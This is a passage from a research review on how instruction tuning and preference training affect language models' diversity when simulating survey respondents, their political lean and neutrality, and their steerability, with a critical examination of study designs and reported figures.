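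But a model can score well on this measure even if its answers carry no information about public opinion. Suppose people's answers split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four ordered options. A model that gives each option 25% scores 0.83, while one that gives the most common answer 100% scores 0.67. The high score of ada, a very small model, could therefore come from spreading probability evenly across the options.

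In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau uses to collect facts such as income, education and health insurance. The base models' answers depended heavily on how the options were ordered and labelled, and small models strongly favoured whichever option was labelled A.

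To remove this bias, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues presented the options in every possible order, or a large sample of orders, and averaged the results. If a model gives option A a 70% probability regardless of which answer is labelled A, it will average 50/50 on a yes-or-no question. After averaging, the base models' answers were close to uniform on every question, including those where most Americans give the same answer.

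Tuned models favoured the letter A about as strongly as base models did. When averaged over answer orders, their answers varied more from question to question than those of base models, so the content of the questions had more influence, but they were still closer to a uniform distribution than to the census. Even GPT-4, the best match, was closer to the census on only six of the 25 questions. Averaging also creates spread, because a model that always picks A ends up with an equal share for each answer. High entropy after averaging therefore does not mean that a tuned model expresses varied opinions.

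On the Pew questions, models also appeared to best represent the groups whose answers were closest to uniform. Santurkar and colleagues had checked that their results held when the options were reordered, but this does not answer the objection, because a nearly uniform distribution scores well in any order.

Order bias has persisted in more recent small models. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for Phi-3-mini-Instruct, a tuned model, the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1.

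*SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests in which models predict human behaviour, found that base models were more accurate on questions where people disagree, while instruction-tuned models were more accurate where people agree. One would expect this whenever one model spreads its answers and the other concentrates them, even if neither knew much about the questions. A fair test therefore has to compare the models with a uniform guess, and it should also avoid lettered options.

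### Sampling answers and stating percentages

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3 32B on 59 four-option questions about economic issues that Pew asked in 2019. The models answered for the American public as a whole and for six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

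The study separates two tasks. In emulation, the model answers as a single respondent, and 100 such answers to each question form the distribution. In estimation, the model states the percentages itself. A tuned model might always answer "yes" as a respondent and still correctly state that 60% of people say yes.

For emulation, the models answered in their own words without seeing the options. The base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant might already have said "I am a Democrat." The researchers instructed the tuned models to simulate a survey participant and set the models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. A judge model then matched each answer to one of the options or marked it unusable. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 74% of 200 sampled answers. On average, it matched between 79% and 87% of each base model's answers to an option.

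The table shows the average errors over the seven populations. Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or the share of answers that would have to change to make them equal. The Wasserstein distance also depends on how far the answers would have to move. Grief-Albert and colleagues did not divide it by $N-1$.

| Model | Emulation, TV | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TV | Estimation, Wasserstein |
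|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
| Uniform guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation for every population and on both measures. The tuned models were better at estimation in the Qwen and 32B pairs. The two 7B models were about equal at estimation, and both did worse than a uniform guess.

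The evidence that the base models beat a uniform guess is much weaker than the evidence that they beat the tuned models. They beat the uniform guess in 20 of 21 comparisons (three models, seven populations) on Wasserstein distance, but in only 11 on total variation. On total variation, all three base models beat it for Democrats and very liberal people, whose answers were furthest from uniform, and none did for Republicans or very conservative people. The base models often put probability near the right option, which improves their Wasserstein score, but they were less good at putting it on the right option itself.

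A tuned model's stated percentages can predict survey results better than the distribution its base model produces. For Olmo 32B, the total variation error was 0.185 for the tuned model's stated percentages and 0.274 for the base model's distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports a similar gap within a single tuned model, GPT-4o. On 100 Pew questions, its error was 0.22 when it stated the distribution and 0.46 when it answered as 100 different people. Tuned models evidently keep much of their knowledge of how opinions vary, even though their sampled answers do not reflect it.

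### The size of group differences

Grief-Albert and colleagues also measured the total variation distance between each pair of the six simulated groups. With the base models, the distances averaged 66% to 70% of those between the human groups. With the tuned models, they were 2.0 to 2.2 times as large as the human ones, which the researchers interpret as a sign of stereotyping.

Sampling error probably makes the base models look better here than they are. Two sets of 80 usable answers drawn from the same uniform distribution over four options would differ by about 0.11 on average. This error is larger for the base models because their answers are more spread out, so their real group differences are probably smaller than 70% of the human ones.

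The base models were also somewhat better at identifying which groups differ most. The rank correlation between simulated and human group distances was 0.61 to 0.75 for the base models and 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned ones, but it was almost the same within the 32B pair (0.61 and 0.59). Each correlation uses 15 distances among six groups, so one badly simulated group can affect five of the distances.

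### The World Values Survey

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) tracks the spread of answers through the stages of post-training. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as family, religion and trust. Ziaei selected 10,000 respondent-question pairs, covering six questions and 12 countries. For each pair, the model received a description of the respondent's age, sex, country, religion and general values in about 60 words, and returned a number on the answer scale.

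The dispersion ratio compares the standard deviation of the model's answers with that of the human answers:

$$\sigma_r=\frac{\sigma_{model}}{\sigma_{human}}.$$

For each question in each country, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the model's answers by that of people's answers, then averaged the ratios. A ratio of 1 means that the model's answers are as spread out as people's. The table shows how the Llama 3.1 70B base model changes through the stages of Tülu 3. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that match the respondent's own.

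| Model | Dispersion ratio | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.22 | 50.3% | 0.52 |
| SFT | 0.59 | 51.2% | 0.71 |
| DPO | 0.64 | 49.7% | 0.69 |
| RLVR | 0.60 | 50.6% | 0.69 |

SFT removed about half of the spread, and accuracy hardly changed. The small rise at DPO is well within the uncertainty of the estimates. All four models were less accurate than always predicting the most common answer to each question, which would be right 52.6% of the time.

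The base model's answers had 22% more spread than people's. Its distributions were still the closest to the human ones by Wasserstein distance, but its wrong answers tended to be further from the respondent's actual answer. Its average error, counting correct answers as zero, was 1.12 scale points, compared with 0.93 after SFT. Some of its extra spread was therefore probably noise.

Ziaei ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable token, so identical prompts get identical answers. Any spread within a country must therefore come from differences between the descriptions. Ziaei estimated that the descriptions explain only a small part of human variation, so even a perfect predictor of the average answer for each description would have a dispersion ratio of about 0.31.

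A model that picks the most probable answer can exceed 1 without error, because a small change in the odds can switch its choice from one end of the scale to the other. This makes 1 a poor target at temperature 0. The fall from 1.22 to 0.59 means that the tuned model's top answer varies less from one description to the next. It does not measure how much spread remains in the probabilities behind those answers.

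Sampling at temperature 1 might restore some of the spread lost at SFT, but Ziaei tried higher temperatures only on two models with further training on survey answers. For a survey-tuned version of Tülu 3 DPO, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 changed 3.7% of the answers and moved the ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. For a survey-tuned Qwen 3.5 9B, the ratio rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Ziaei did not run the test on the base model or the ordinary Tülu 3 checkpoints.

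The switch from a plain-text prompt to a chat template may account for part of the drop too.

A difference between countries is harder to attribute to the prompt. The base model's dispersion ratio was about the same for five rich Western countries (1.21) as for the other seven (1.22), which included Nigeria, Ethiopia and Bangladesh. After SFT, the ratio fell to 0.81 for the Western countries and 0.43 for the others. Ziaei suggested that the other populations may be less well represented in the training data, but did not measure this. All the prompts were in English. Qwen 3.5 9B showed almost no such gap, so it does not appear in every model family.

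### Training on survey answers

The survey-tuned Tülu 3 model was the most accurate in Ziaei's study, at 57.9%, and had one of the lowest dispersion ratios (0.11 for Nigeria). Ziaei concludes that current training methods sacrifice diversity for accuracy.

How accuracy is measured explains part of this trade-off. Suppose that 60% of the people who fit a description say yes and 40% say no. A model that always answers yes is right 60% of the time, while one that answers yes at random 60% of the time matches the population's split but is right only 52% of the time ($0.6^2+0.4^2$). Rewarding a model for matching individuals' answers therefore pushes it toward always giving the majority answer.

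Training can instead target the whole distribution of answers. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) used 3,229 Pew questions to train models to reduce the KL divergence between the human distribution and the models' probabilities for the options. On OpinionQA questions outside the training set, the Wasserstein distance between Llama 2 7B's distribution and the human one fell from 0.173 with the best prompt to 0.106 after training. A uniform guess scored 0.178, and two samples of real people differed by about 0.031. Before training, the model was barely better than a uniform guess, which supports the objection to lettered questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised.

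*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) also found that survey training could widen the spread. On 22 questions, the average variance of the simulated answers rose from 0.06 to 0.09 after training, compared with 0.10 among people. Survey training can therefore narrow a model's answers or restore their variety, and the training target is one likely reason for the difference.

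### Differences between people and within one person

A simulated population can split evenly on a yes-or-no question in two ways. Half of its members may always answer yes and the other half always no, or every member may answer at random. The overall distribution is the same in both cases, but only in the first do members hold different opinions.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, the paper behind the Kempner Institute's work on simulated populations, separated the two by asking each simulated person the same question twice. The person had to name the colour that he or she most associated with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation". For 199 words and 150 simulated people, the researchers compared how much each person's two choices differed ($\Delta E_{internal}$) with how much choices differed between people ($\Delta E_{population}$). The score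 for a word is the average, over the set of people $S$, of

$$\frac{|\Delta E_{internal}-\Delta E_{population}|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

If one person's choices are typically 10 units apart and different people's choices are 30 units apart, the score is about 14. If every choice is random, the two differences are about equal and the score is close to 0. Real people scored 15.82 on average.

In another task, the simulated people judged which of two animals or politicians was more similar to a third. A statistical model then grouped their judgments and estimated the probability that the population held more than one concept of each item. Among real people, the estimate was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians.

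All the models were much less diverse than people in the colour task, and only a few models without preference tuning reached the human level in the similarity task. Preference-tuned models were generally no more diverse than the models they were compared with, except for the Gemma models in some settings. In a regression, preference tuning lowered the probability of several concepts by 0.079. For the colour task, the coefficient was −0.495, which is small if it is in the same units as the human score of 15.82.

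These results concern preference tuning and do not compare base models with assistants. Four of the five pairs compare a preference-tuned model with another fine-tuned one. The fifth included the Llama 2 base model, but Murthy and colleagues dropped that model from both tasks because too many of its answers were invalid. Two of the other four pairs compare assistants from different developers, so their SFT data may differ as well.

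The experiments also show that noise is easily mistaken for a varied population. Besides demographic descriptions, such as age, occupation and home town, the researchers tried putting unrelated Wikipedia sentences, or the same sentences with the words shuffled, before the question. The irrelevant text raised diversity more than the descriptions did, so the differences between simulated people are probably weak evidence of real opinions.

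### An assistant playing a part

Grief-Albert and colleagues explain their results with the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah proposed in 2026. On this view, a base model can write as any of the many kinds of people in its pretraining data, and post-training teaches it to write as one character, a helpful assistant. When a user asks a tuned model to answer as a Republican, it answers as the assistant would when imitating one. The imitation draws on one character's idea of the group, so the answers become uniform and stereotyped. Estimation suits the assistant because it involves a factual question, which a helpful assistant would answer as well as it could.

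They also mention a simpler explanation, that post-training lowers the entropy of the model's outputs without involving any character. If a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time, sampled opinions lose their variety, but the model's estimate of a percentage doesn't suffer, because that task has a single best answer. Either explanation would therefore predict the contrast between emulation and estimation.

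Exaggerated group differences are also inconclusive, because they can arise without stereotyping. Suppose that 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 20 points. If a model reproduces these shares, halving its temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them, which gives 69% and 31%, a gap of 38 points.

Jang and colleagues found the same loss of spread in a task where the model had nobody to imitate, which is some evidence for the entropy explanation. They asked models for random draws from a stated distribution, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split, and measured the total variation distance between the distribution of 200 answers and the target. Averaged over five targets, the tuned version was further from the target than its base model for Llama 3.1 8B (0.34 against 0.19), Mistral 7B (0.45 against 0.20) and Qwen2.5 7B (0.54 against 0.20). However, the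 tuned Llama reproduced the 70/30 split better than its base model did.

In OLMo 2, the error rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Unlike in Ziaei's results for Tülu 3, DPO increased the error about as much as SFT did.

Jang and colleagues also ruled out the prompt as the only cause. They kept it fixed and changed the weights gradually from those of the base model to those of the tuned one:

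$$\theta_\alpha=\theta_{base}+\alpha(\theta_{tuned}-\theta_{base}).$$

As $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 1, the error rose from 0.236 in the OLMo 2 base model to 0.317 in the SFT model, and from 0.198 in Qwen2.5 to 0.459 in its tuned version. In Qwen, the probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Training therefore concentrates the model's choices even when the input stays the same.

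This makes it less likely that the loss of spread depends on one character imitating another. The assistant character could still contribute to the loss, since a person who always answers in character could also have a favourite number.

The two explanations predict different changes in a group's answers. If tuning only sharpens the distribution, each group's most common answer should become more common, so if the base model has 60% of a group opposing a policy, the tuned model should have more than 60% opposing it. If the tuned model is an assistant imitating the group, its answers might instead shift towards the one it would give for itself, or towards a stereotype that most of the group does not fit. The best test questions are therefore those where most of a group disagrees with the assistant's usual answer.

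One of Ziaei's questions asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. GPT-4o and the survey-tuned Tülu 3 model answered 1 for every respondent, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. The assistant's own moral view may have overridden the description of the respondent, but sharpening could produce the same result because 1 is also the most common human answer overall.

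Differences between groups could also help distinguish sharpening from stereotyping. Sharpening widens the gap between groups with opposite majorities, but it can narrow the gap between groups that mostly agree. If 90% of one group and 80% of another support a policy, squaring the probabilities gives 99% and 94%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to about 5. Stereotyping should exaggerate the difference in both cases. Someone could test this with the answers Grief-Albert and colleagues already collected by separating the questions on which two groups have the same majority from the rest.

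Grief-Albert and colleagues also propose examining the models' internal representations. If a tuned model uses the same representation of an assistant whenever it answers as a Democrat, a Republican or a Protestant, that would support the persona explanation. They also suggest repeating the emulation test after each stage of post-training to see when the variety disappears. Every checkpoint should get the same prompt, as in Jang and colleagues' experiment.

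## Taking a side on contested questions

When nobody asks a model to imitate a particular group, its default response to a political question may be to support one side, describe both or decline to answer. One recent comparison found that tuned models give more neutral answers than their base models, while others found that tuned models give more partisan answers, and both findings can be true of the same model.

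### Neutral answers to politicians' posts

In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to politicians' posts on X. Their collection, WorldPOLL, contains 4,600 posts by about 200 politicians in 23 countries, published between January 2023 and April 2026. Half come from ruling blocs and half from the opposition. The researchers translated the posts into English and used a language model to pick out the controversial ones.

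For each post, a model had to identify the political position and then label its own view of it as support, oppose, neutral or not sure. Five separate prompts asked whether the model was aligned with the position, favoured it, found it compatible with its usual responses, agreed with it or supported it. These questions mean much the same thing, so a model with a settled view should give the same answer to all five.

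The table gives results for three matched pairs. The last two columns leave out "neutral" and "not sure" answers, so only changes between support and opposition lower agreement.

| Model | Neutral, base | Neutral, tuned | Agreement, base | Agreement, tuned | Agreement on sides, base | Agreement on sides, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% | 60.8% | 49.5% | 67.8% | 68.2% |
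| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% | 56.9% | 61.7% | 70.1% | 73.9% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% | 56.5% | 54.2% | 63.0% | 70.3% |

Neutral answers became more common in all three pairs. Gemma's overall agreement fell by 11 points, but its agreement on sides hardly changed. Its extra inconsistency therefore came from alternating between taking a side and staying neutral, rather than from switching sides from one prompt to the next.

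The base models rarely answered "neutral", but they could also avoid taking a side by answering "not sure", so the neutral rates alone do not show how often each model took a side. The Llama base model gave no neutral answers, yet leaving out "neutral" and "not sure" raised its agreement from 56.9% to 70.1%, so the omitted answers must have been "not sure". Tuning may partly have replaced "not sure" answers with "neutral" ones.

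The order of the labels could also have affected the comparison. Every prompt listed support first and neutral third. Base models often favour an option because of its position, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found with census questions. A base model that always picked the first label would seem supportive and perfectly consistent.

The rise in agreement on sides may come partly from having fewer answers to compare. If agreement requires every non-neutral answer to a post to match, a model that gives more neutral answers gets a higher score because fewer answers have to match. For example, if 90% of a model's side-taking answers to a post are "support", five such answers all match 59% of the time, while three all match 73% of the time.

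Osman and colleagues suggest that developers have tried to make their assistants politically neutral. But in their main test, which asked models to choose a position from a list and also to write a reply to each post and a comment on it, few neutral positions stayed the same across all the methods. The prompts for written answers told the model to express a clear opinion, so a model that chose "neutral" from the list might well take a side when writing.

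### Policy questions without a neutral option

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, asked language models 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of 60,000 Americans. They told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer with only the word "Support" or "Oppose".

The researchers ran each model ten times, half with the options reversed, and kept its most common answer to each question. To place models and voters on one scale, they used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of answers that varies most between respondents. Strong Democrats averaged about −3 on this scale and strong Republicans about 4.2.

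| Model | Conservative answers, base | Conservative answers, tuned | Variance, base | Variance, tuned | Shift towards Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 3 | 41% | 21% | 0.97 | 0.67 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 17% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 20% | 1.00 | 0.63 | 3.4 |

All three tuned models ended up at about −2.75, close to the average for strong Democrats. The models shifted in the same direction on questions from the 2024 survey. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduces or greatly strengthens the partisan lean. Llama's base model already leaned towards the Democrats on the 2022 questions, at −1.73, so pretraining accounted for much of its final position.

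The variance columns measure ideological consistency. Aldahoul and colleagues scored each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal answer as −1, then computed the variance, which is 1 when the answers split evenly and 0 when they all fall on one side. The median voter scored 0.79 and strong partisans averaged 0.61, so the tuned models were about as consistent as strong partisans. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance and label it exploratory.

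The lower variance is not separate evidence of a more coherent ideology. If a share $p$ of the answers is conservative, the variance is

$$1-(2p-1)^2=4p(1-p).$$

It depends only on $p$, so a model that goes from 46% conservative answers to 20% must score as more consistent, whichever answers changed. The study gives Falcon's shares as 37% and 20%, apparently as shares of all 46 questions. The table instead uses the 41 and 42 questions that Falcon's two versions validly answered, which matches the published variances.

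A base model that scores near the centre may also not hold moderate views. Some proposals in the survey are liberal and others conservative, so a model that supported them all would get a mixed score. The researchers excluded a fourth base model, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. Reversing the options detects that bias, but not a preference for the word "Support". The evidence that the tuned models lean towards the Democrats is therefore better than the evidence that the base models are moderate.

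How strongly the models lean also varies with the task and the issue. When told to vote on bills as members of the House of Representatives, the tuned models took positions across most of the gap between the two parties. On the survey questions, Mistral Large gave liberal answers about healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones about policing.

### Biden and Trump

In an earlier study, *Hidden Persuaders*, Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) had each model vote 100 times between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, then the presumptive nominees in the 2024 US presidential election. The tuned versions of Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8×7B and Qwen1.5 72B chose Biden every time. Their base models chose him 85, 47 and 100 times, respectively.

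If tuning only sharpens a model's existing preferences, it could turn Llama's 85 votes into 100. Sharpening is a poor explanation for Mixtral, because its base model split almost evenly and sharpening would leave an even split unchanged. Tuning probably changed the direction of Mixtral's answers as well. But a near-even split can also come from a model whose answers depend little on the names. The order of the names may matter too, since all 15 of Llama's votes for Trump came when his name was listed first.

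Potter and colleagues also asked the models open questions about Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics. They replaced the candidates' names in the answers with letters and scored how positive or negative the wording was. Answers about Biden's policies were more positive than answers about Trump's, and the gap was larger in the tuned models. It rose from 0.127 in the base models to 0.184 in the tuned ones when the question asked only what the policies were, from 0.070 to 0.159 when it asked about benefits, and from 0.012 to 0.117 when it asked about harms.

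The lean therefore also appeared outside forced choices. However, the sentiment score came from a dictionary of positive and negative words, which cannot identify a political position. A base model that drifted off topic would also show a smaller sentiment gap between the candidates, even if it would have leaned just as strongly had it stayed on topic.

### More neutral and more one-sided

Suppose a base model gives 50 left-wing answers, 45 right-wing answers and 5 neutral ones, while its tuned version gives 60, 20 and 20. The tuned model is neutral four times as often, but among the answers that take a side, the left-wing share rises from 53% to 75%. A study could therefore find the tuned model more cautious or more partisan, depending on whether it counts neutral answers or only those that take a side.

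A test without a neutral option can also hide neutrality. In a separate check on released models, Aldahoul and colleagues asked the models to answer "as an LLM" instead of pretending to be a voter. Several models then refused to take positions. Those that still answered most of the questions largely repeated their answers as voters, with an average agreement above 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. So a model may decline to give a view as itself but lean strongly when prompted to play a role.

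Neutral responses, such as refusals, can favour one side if a model gives them unevenly. Potter and colleagues found that, across 18 tuned models, the models refused 35.6% of questions about the harms of Biden's policies and 16.9% of those about the harms of Trump's. For questions about benefits, the refusal rates were 15.8% for Biden and 21.0% for Trump. A user who asked all four kinds of question would read more criticism of Trump than of Biden, even if every answer was accurate. The published refusal rates do not include base models, so they cannot show whether tuning caused the imbalance.

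The WorldPOLL comparison and the survey comparison share two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, but tested different sizes, so no matched pair appears in both. We can therefore only infer that tuning makes the same model both more neutral and more one-sided. The inference is reasonable, and someone could check it by giving both tests to the same pairs.

Assistants also differ greatly in how often they stay neutral. IssueBench, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the positions in models' answers when users ask for help writing about political issues. In a Swedish successor from 2026, most answers from a GPT model were neutral on 77 of 107 issues, compared with only 9 for a Grok model. Neither benchmark tests base models, so these figures cannot separate the effects of post-training from those of pretraining. But the gap is wide enough that results for Llama, Gemma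 and Qwen are a poor guide to how neutral other developers' assistants are.

The direction of the lean varies less. On the US survey questions, Aldahoul and colleagues found that every model they tested fell on the Democratic side of the scale, including the Grok models, which were the most conservative on average.

### Different meanings of consistency

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-Laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) found that base models were more consistent than tuned ones. This may not contradict the survey results, because the two studies measured different things. Moore and colleagues compared answers to paraphrases of a question and to related questions on the same topic, among other variations. Aldahoul and colleagues measured whether a model's answers on different issues fell on the same political side.

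A model that supports gun control and opposes abortion regardless of wording is perfectly consistent by the first standard but inconsistent by the second, because one position is liberal and the other conservative. Another model could give liberal answers to 80% of the questions in every survey and still change many individual answers whenever the wording changed.

A model can also be highly consistent across paraphrases without taking a position. If a study measures consistency by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each answer, a base model that always gives 50% to "yes" and 50% to "no" will appear perfectly consistent. A tuned model that gives 95% to "yes" for one wording and 80% for another will appear less consistent, although it favours "yes" both times.

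The result can also depend on whether neutrality counts as a separate answer, as it did for Gemma in WorldPOLL.

All of these tests can miss a bias toward answering "no". In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder found this bias in most models' responses to moral dilemmas. If a user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and then "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", two answers of "no" give opposite advice. The models also favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without chatbot tuning and traced both biases to that tuning.

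WorldPOLL's five prompts would not detect this kind of bias, because they change the verb but never reverse the politician's claim. A habit of agreeing can also look like commitment. In the countries for which Osman and colleagues published results, DictaLM, a tuned model from Israel, mostly sided with whoever had written the post and showed no stable opposition to any political bloc.

### Training towards one side

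A narrow default does less harm if users can override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training a model towards one side also makes it harder to steer towards the other. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism. One question is whether to plan a trip in detail or keep the itinerary flexible.

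The researchers trained 12 copies of a model, one towards each end of each value, and tested them on questions kept out of training. To test default behaviour, they asked each copy to choose an answer but named no perspective. To test steerability, they described one end of the value and told the copy to follow it. To test recognition, they asked only which answer fitted the description. A question counted as steerable or recognised only if the copy got both ends right, so a copy that always picked the side it was trained on would score zero.

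The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the results after the researchers trained the one-sided copies further, using only recognition questions.

| Measure | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Questions steerable both ways | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Questions recognised both ways | 76% | 11% | 94% |

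Averaging over copies trained in opposite directions makes the starting default exactly 50%. Steerability fell to 27% after only 48 of more than 1,300 updates. The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

The loss was much smaller when the models wrote their own answers. A judge model rated these from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning balance and 7 meaning full agreement with the requested side. When that side was the opposite of the one used in training, the average score fell from 6.28 to 5.12. The copies could still argue for the other side, though less fully, even when they almost never chose it from a pair of options. Part of the collapse in the multiple-choice scores therefore came from a habit of picking one kind of option.

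The same habit could explain the fall in recognition. Dierking and colleagues interpret the joint decline as a sign that the models could no longer tell which answer the other side would give, rather than that they refused to give it. But a copy that had learned to always pick the collectivist option would fail the recognition test even if it understood both options. The quick recovery also suggests the knowledge was still there, although recognition prompts are so similar to steering prompts that the extra training may have been practice for the steering test.

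Recognition was not necessary for steering. Before any one-sided training, Llama could follow both sides on 88% of questions but recognised both on only 76%, so on at least 12% of questions it could follow both sides without passing the recognition test.

The researchers repeated the experiment with Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans have opposite majorities. These questions were the closest to ordinary political disputes, and one-sided training had a milder effect on them. Before training, the model already gave the liberal group's answer 82% of the time. One-sided training lowered steerability only moderately, from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%.

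### Disagreement among raters

Dierking and colleagues also trained Llama with a reward model and a KL penalty, and varied how much the simulated raters disagreed. With the lightest penalty, the trained side's share of default answers was 92% when all the preference labels favoured that side, 93% when three quarters did, and 70% when 55% did.

The reward model was trained on labels split 75/25, but it scored the majority's answer higher on nearly all questions, including new ones. Reinforcement learning then favoured that answer almost everywhere. As a result, the finished model gave the minority's answer by default on only about 7% of questions, although a quarter of the raters had disagreed with the majority.

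A heavier KL penalty keeps the model closer to its starting point, so it should protect steerability. It did in the multiple-choice test, where steerability fell more slowly, but in written answers the score for following the requested side was lower with a penalty weight of 0.1 (4.31) than with a weight of 0.001 (5.38). Kirk and colleagues found a similar reversal when they measured the variety of summaries. The judge rejected about a third of the written answers as malformed at both weights, so the training may have damaged the models in ways unrelated to perspective.

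### What ordinary post-training does to steerability

These experiments measure the effect of further training on a single value, which is much narrower than training on the mixture of data behind a commercial assistant. They do not compare base models with assistants. Dierking and colleagues call their three starting points base models, but one of them, GPT-4.1 mini, is a finished assistant. They identify the other two as Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 and describe using chat templates, so those may also have been tuned already.

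Sorensen and colleagues, whom Dierking and colleagues cite, provide more direct evidence. They found that released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks that involve imitating a person after seeing a few of that person's answers. This kind of test may suit base models better than an explicit instruction would, because continuing a pattern from examples resembles pretraining.

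Tuned assistants can still argue for a position on request. In an experiment with about 1,500 American voters, Aldahoul and colleagues had models discuss gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Models told to argue one side moved voters' views by over 10 percentage points more than models without such instructions, which had no detectable effect on opinion despite their measured political lean.

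### Setting the default directly

To prevent a one-sided default, Dierking and colleagues propose letting the developer decide how often each perspective should appear. Training then adds a second penalty when the model departs from those target shares. If $p_{RLHF}(s)$ is the share of answers that would express perspective $s$ under ordinary RLHF, and $q(s)$ is the target, the best possible model has shares

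$$p^*(s)\propto p_{RLHF}(s)^{1-\alpha}\,q(s)^{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the new penalty's weight divided by the sum of both penalty weights. If RLHF would produce a 99/1 split and the target is 50/50, equal weights ($\alpha=0.5$) give a split of about 91/9. Within each perspective, the answers keep the relative probabilities that RLHF would have given them, so the method changes only how often the model takes each side.

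The tested version applies the target to all relevant prompts together, so a model could meet a 50/50 target by taking one side on half the questions and the opposite side on the rest, without being neutral or varying its answer to any single question. In two trial runs, the distribution of positions moved closer to the target, but the model still learned to favour the rewarded side of a different value. No one has yet tested whether the method also preserves steerability.

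## What the study designs can and cannot show

Nearly all the comparisons so far use a base model and a tuned model with the same pretraining. They differ much more in what else they hold constant. The table covers seven of the studies. "Separate" in the quality column means the researchers measured quality alongside diversity but did not remove the bad outputs.

| Study | Same pretraining | Same prompt format | Same decoding | Quality filter | Human judges | Training repeated or varied |
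|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate | No (GPT-4) | KL weight and model size |
| Lake and colleagues | Yes | Varied for the base model | Yes | Separate | No (GPT-4) | No |
| West and Potts | Yes | No | Varied as a check | Valid numbers only | Yes, for poems | No |
| Peeperkorn and colleagues | Yes | Same story openings | Yes | Separate | Human stories as reference | No |
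| Karouzos and colleagues | Yes | Not reported | Yes | Six of 15 tasks | No (GPT-4.1 mini) | No |
| Li and colleagues | Yes | Same instruction in a control | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ziaei | Yes | No | Yes | Separate | Survey answers as reference | Survey training added for some models |

Kirk and colleagues compared SFT with RLHF, so the table's "yes" for prompt format in their study does not apply to the harder comparison with a base model. Some studies outside the table control one factor well. Shypula and colleagues counted only programs that ran and compared models within one prompt format at a time. Juzek and Ward gave both versions of Llama the same prompt.

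### Different prompts

*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the prompt format matters when the weights stay the same. It gave each instruction to five tuned models from five developers, once inside the chat template and once without it. On six tasks, each model wrote ten answers to each of 512 prompts at temperature 1.

In 29 of the 30 comparisons, the bare instruction produced more varied answers than the same instruction in a dialogue layout with special markers. Averaged over the five models, the embedding distance between answers was 9% higher for writing sentences from given words, 27% higher on WritingPrompts and 75% higher on ROCStory, a collection of short everyday stories. Replacing the special markers with made-up ones, or with plain-text labels for the user and the assistant, restored only part of the lost variety, so the dialogue layout reduces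 variety even without the special markers.

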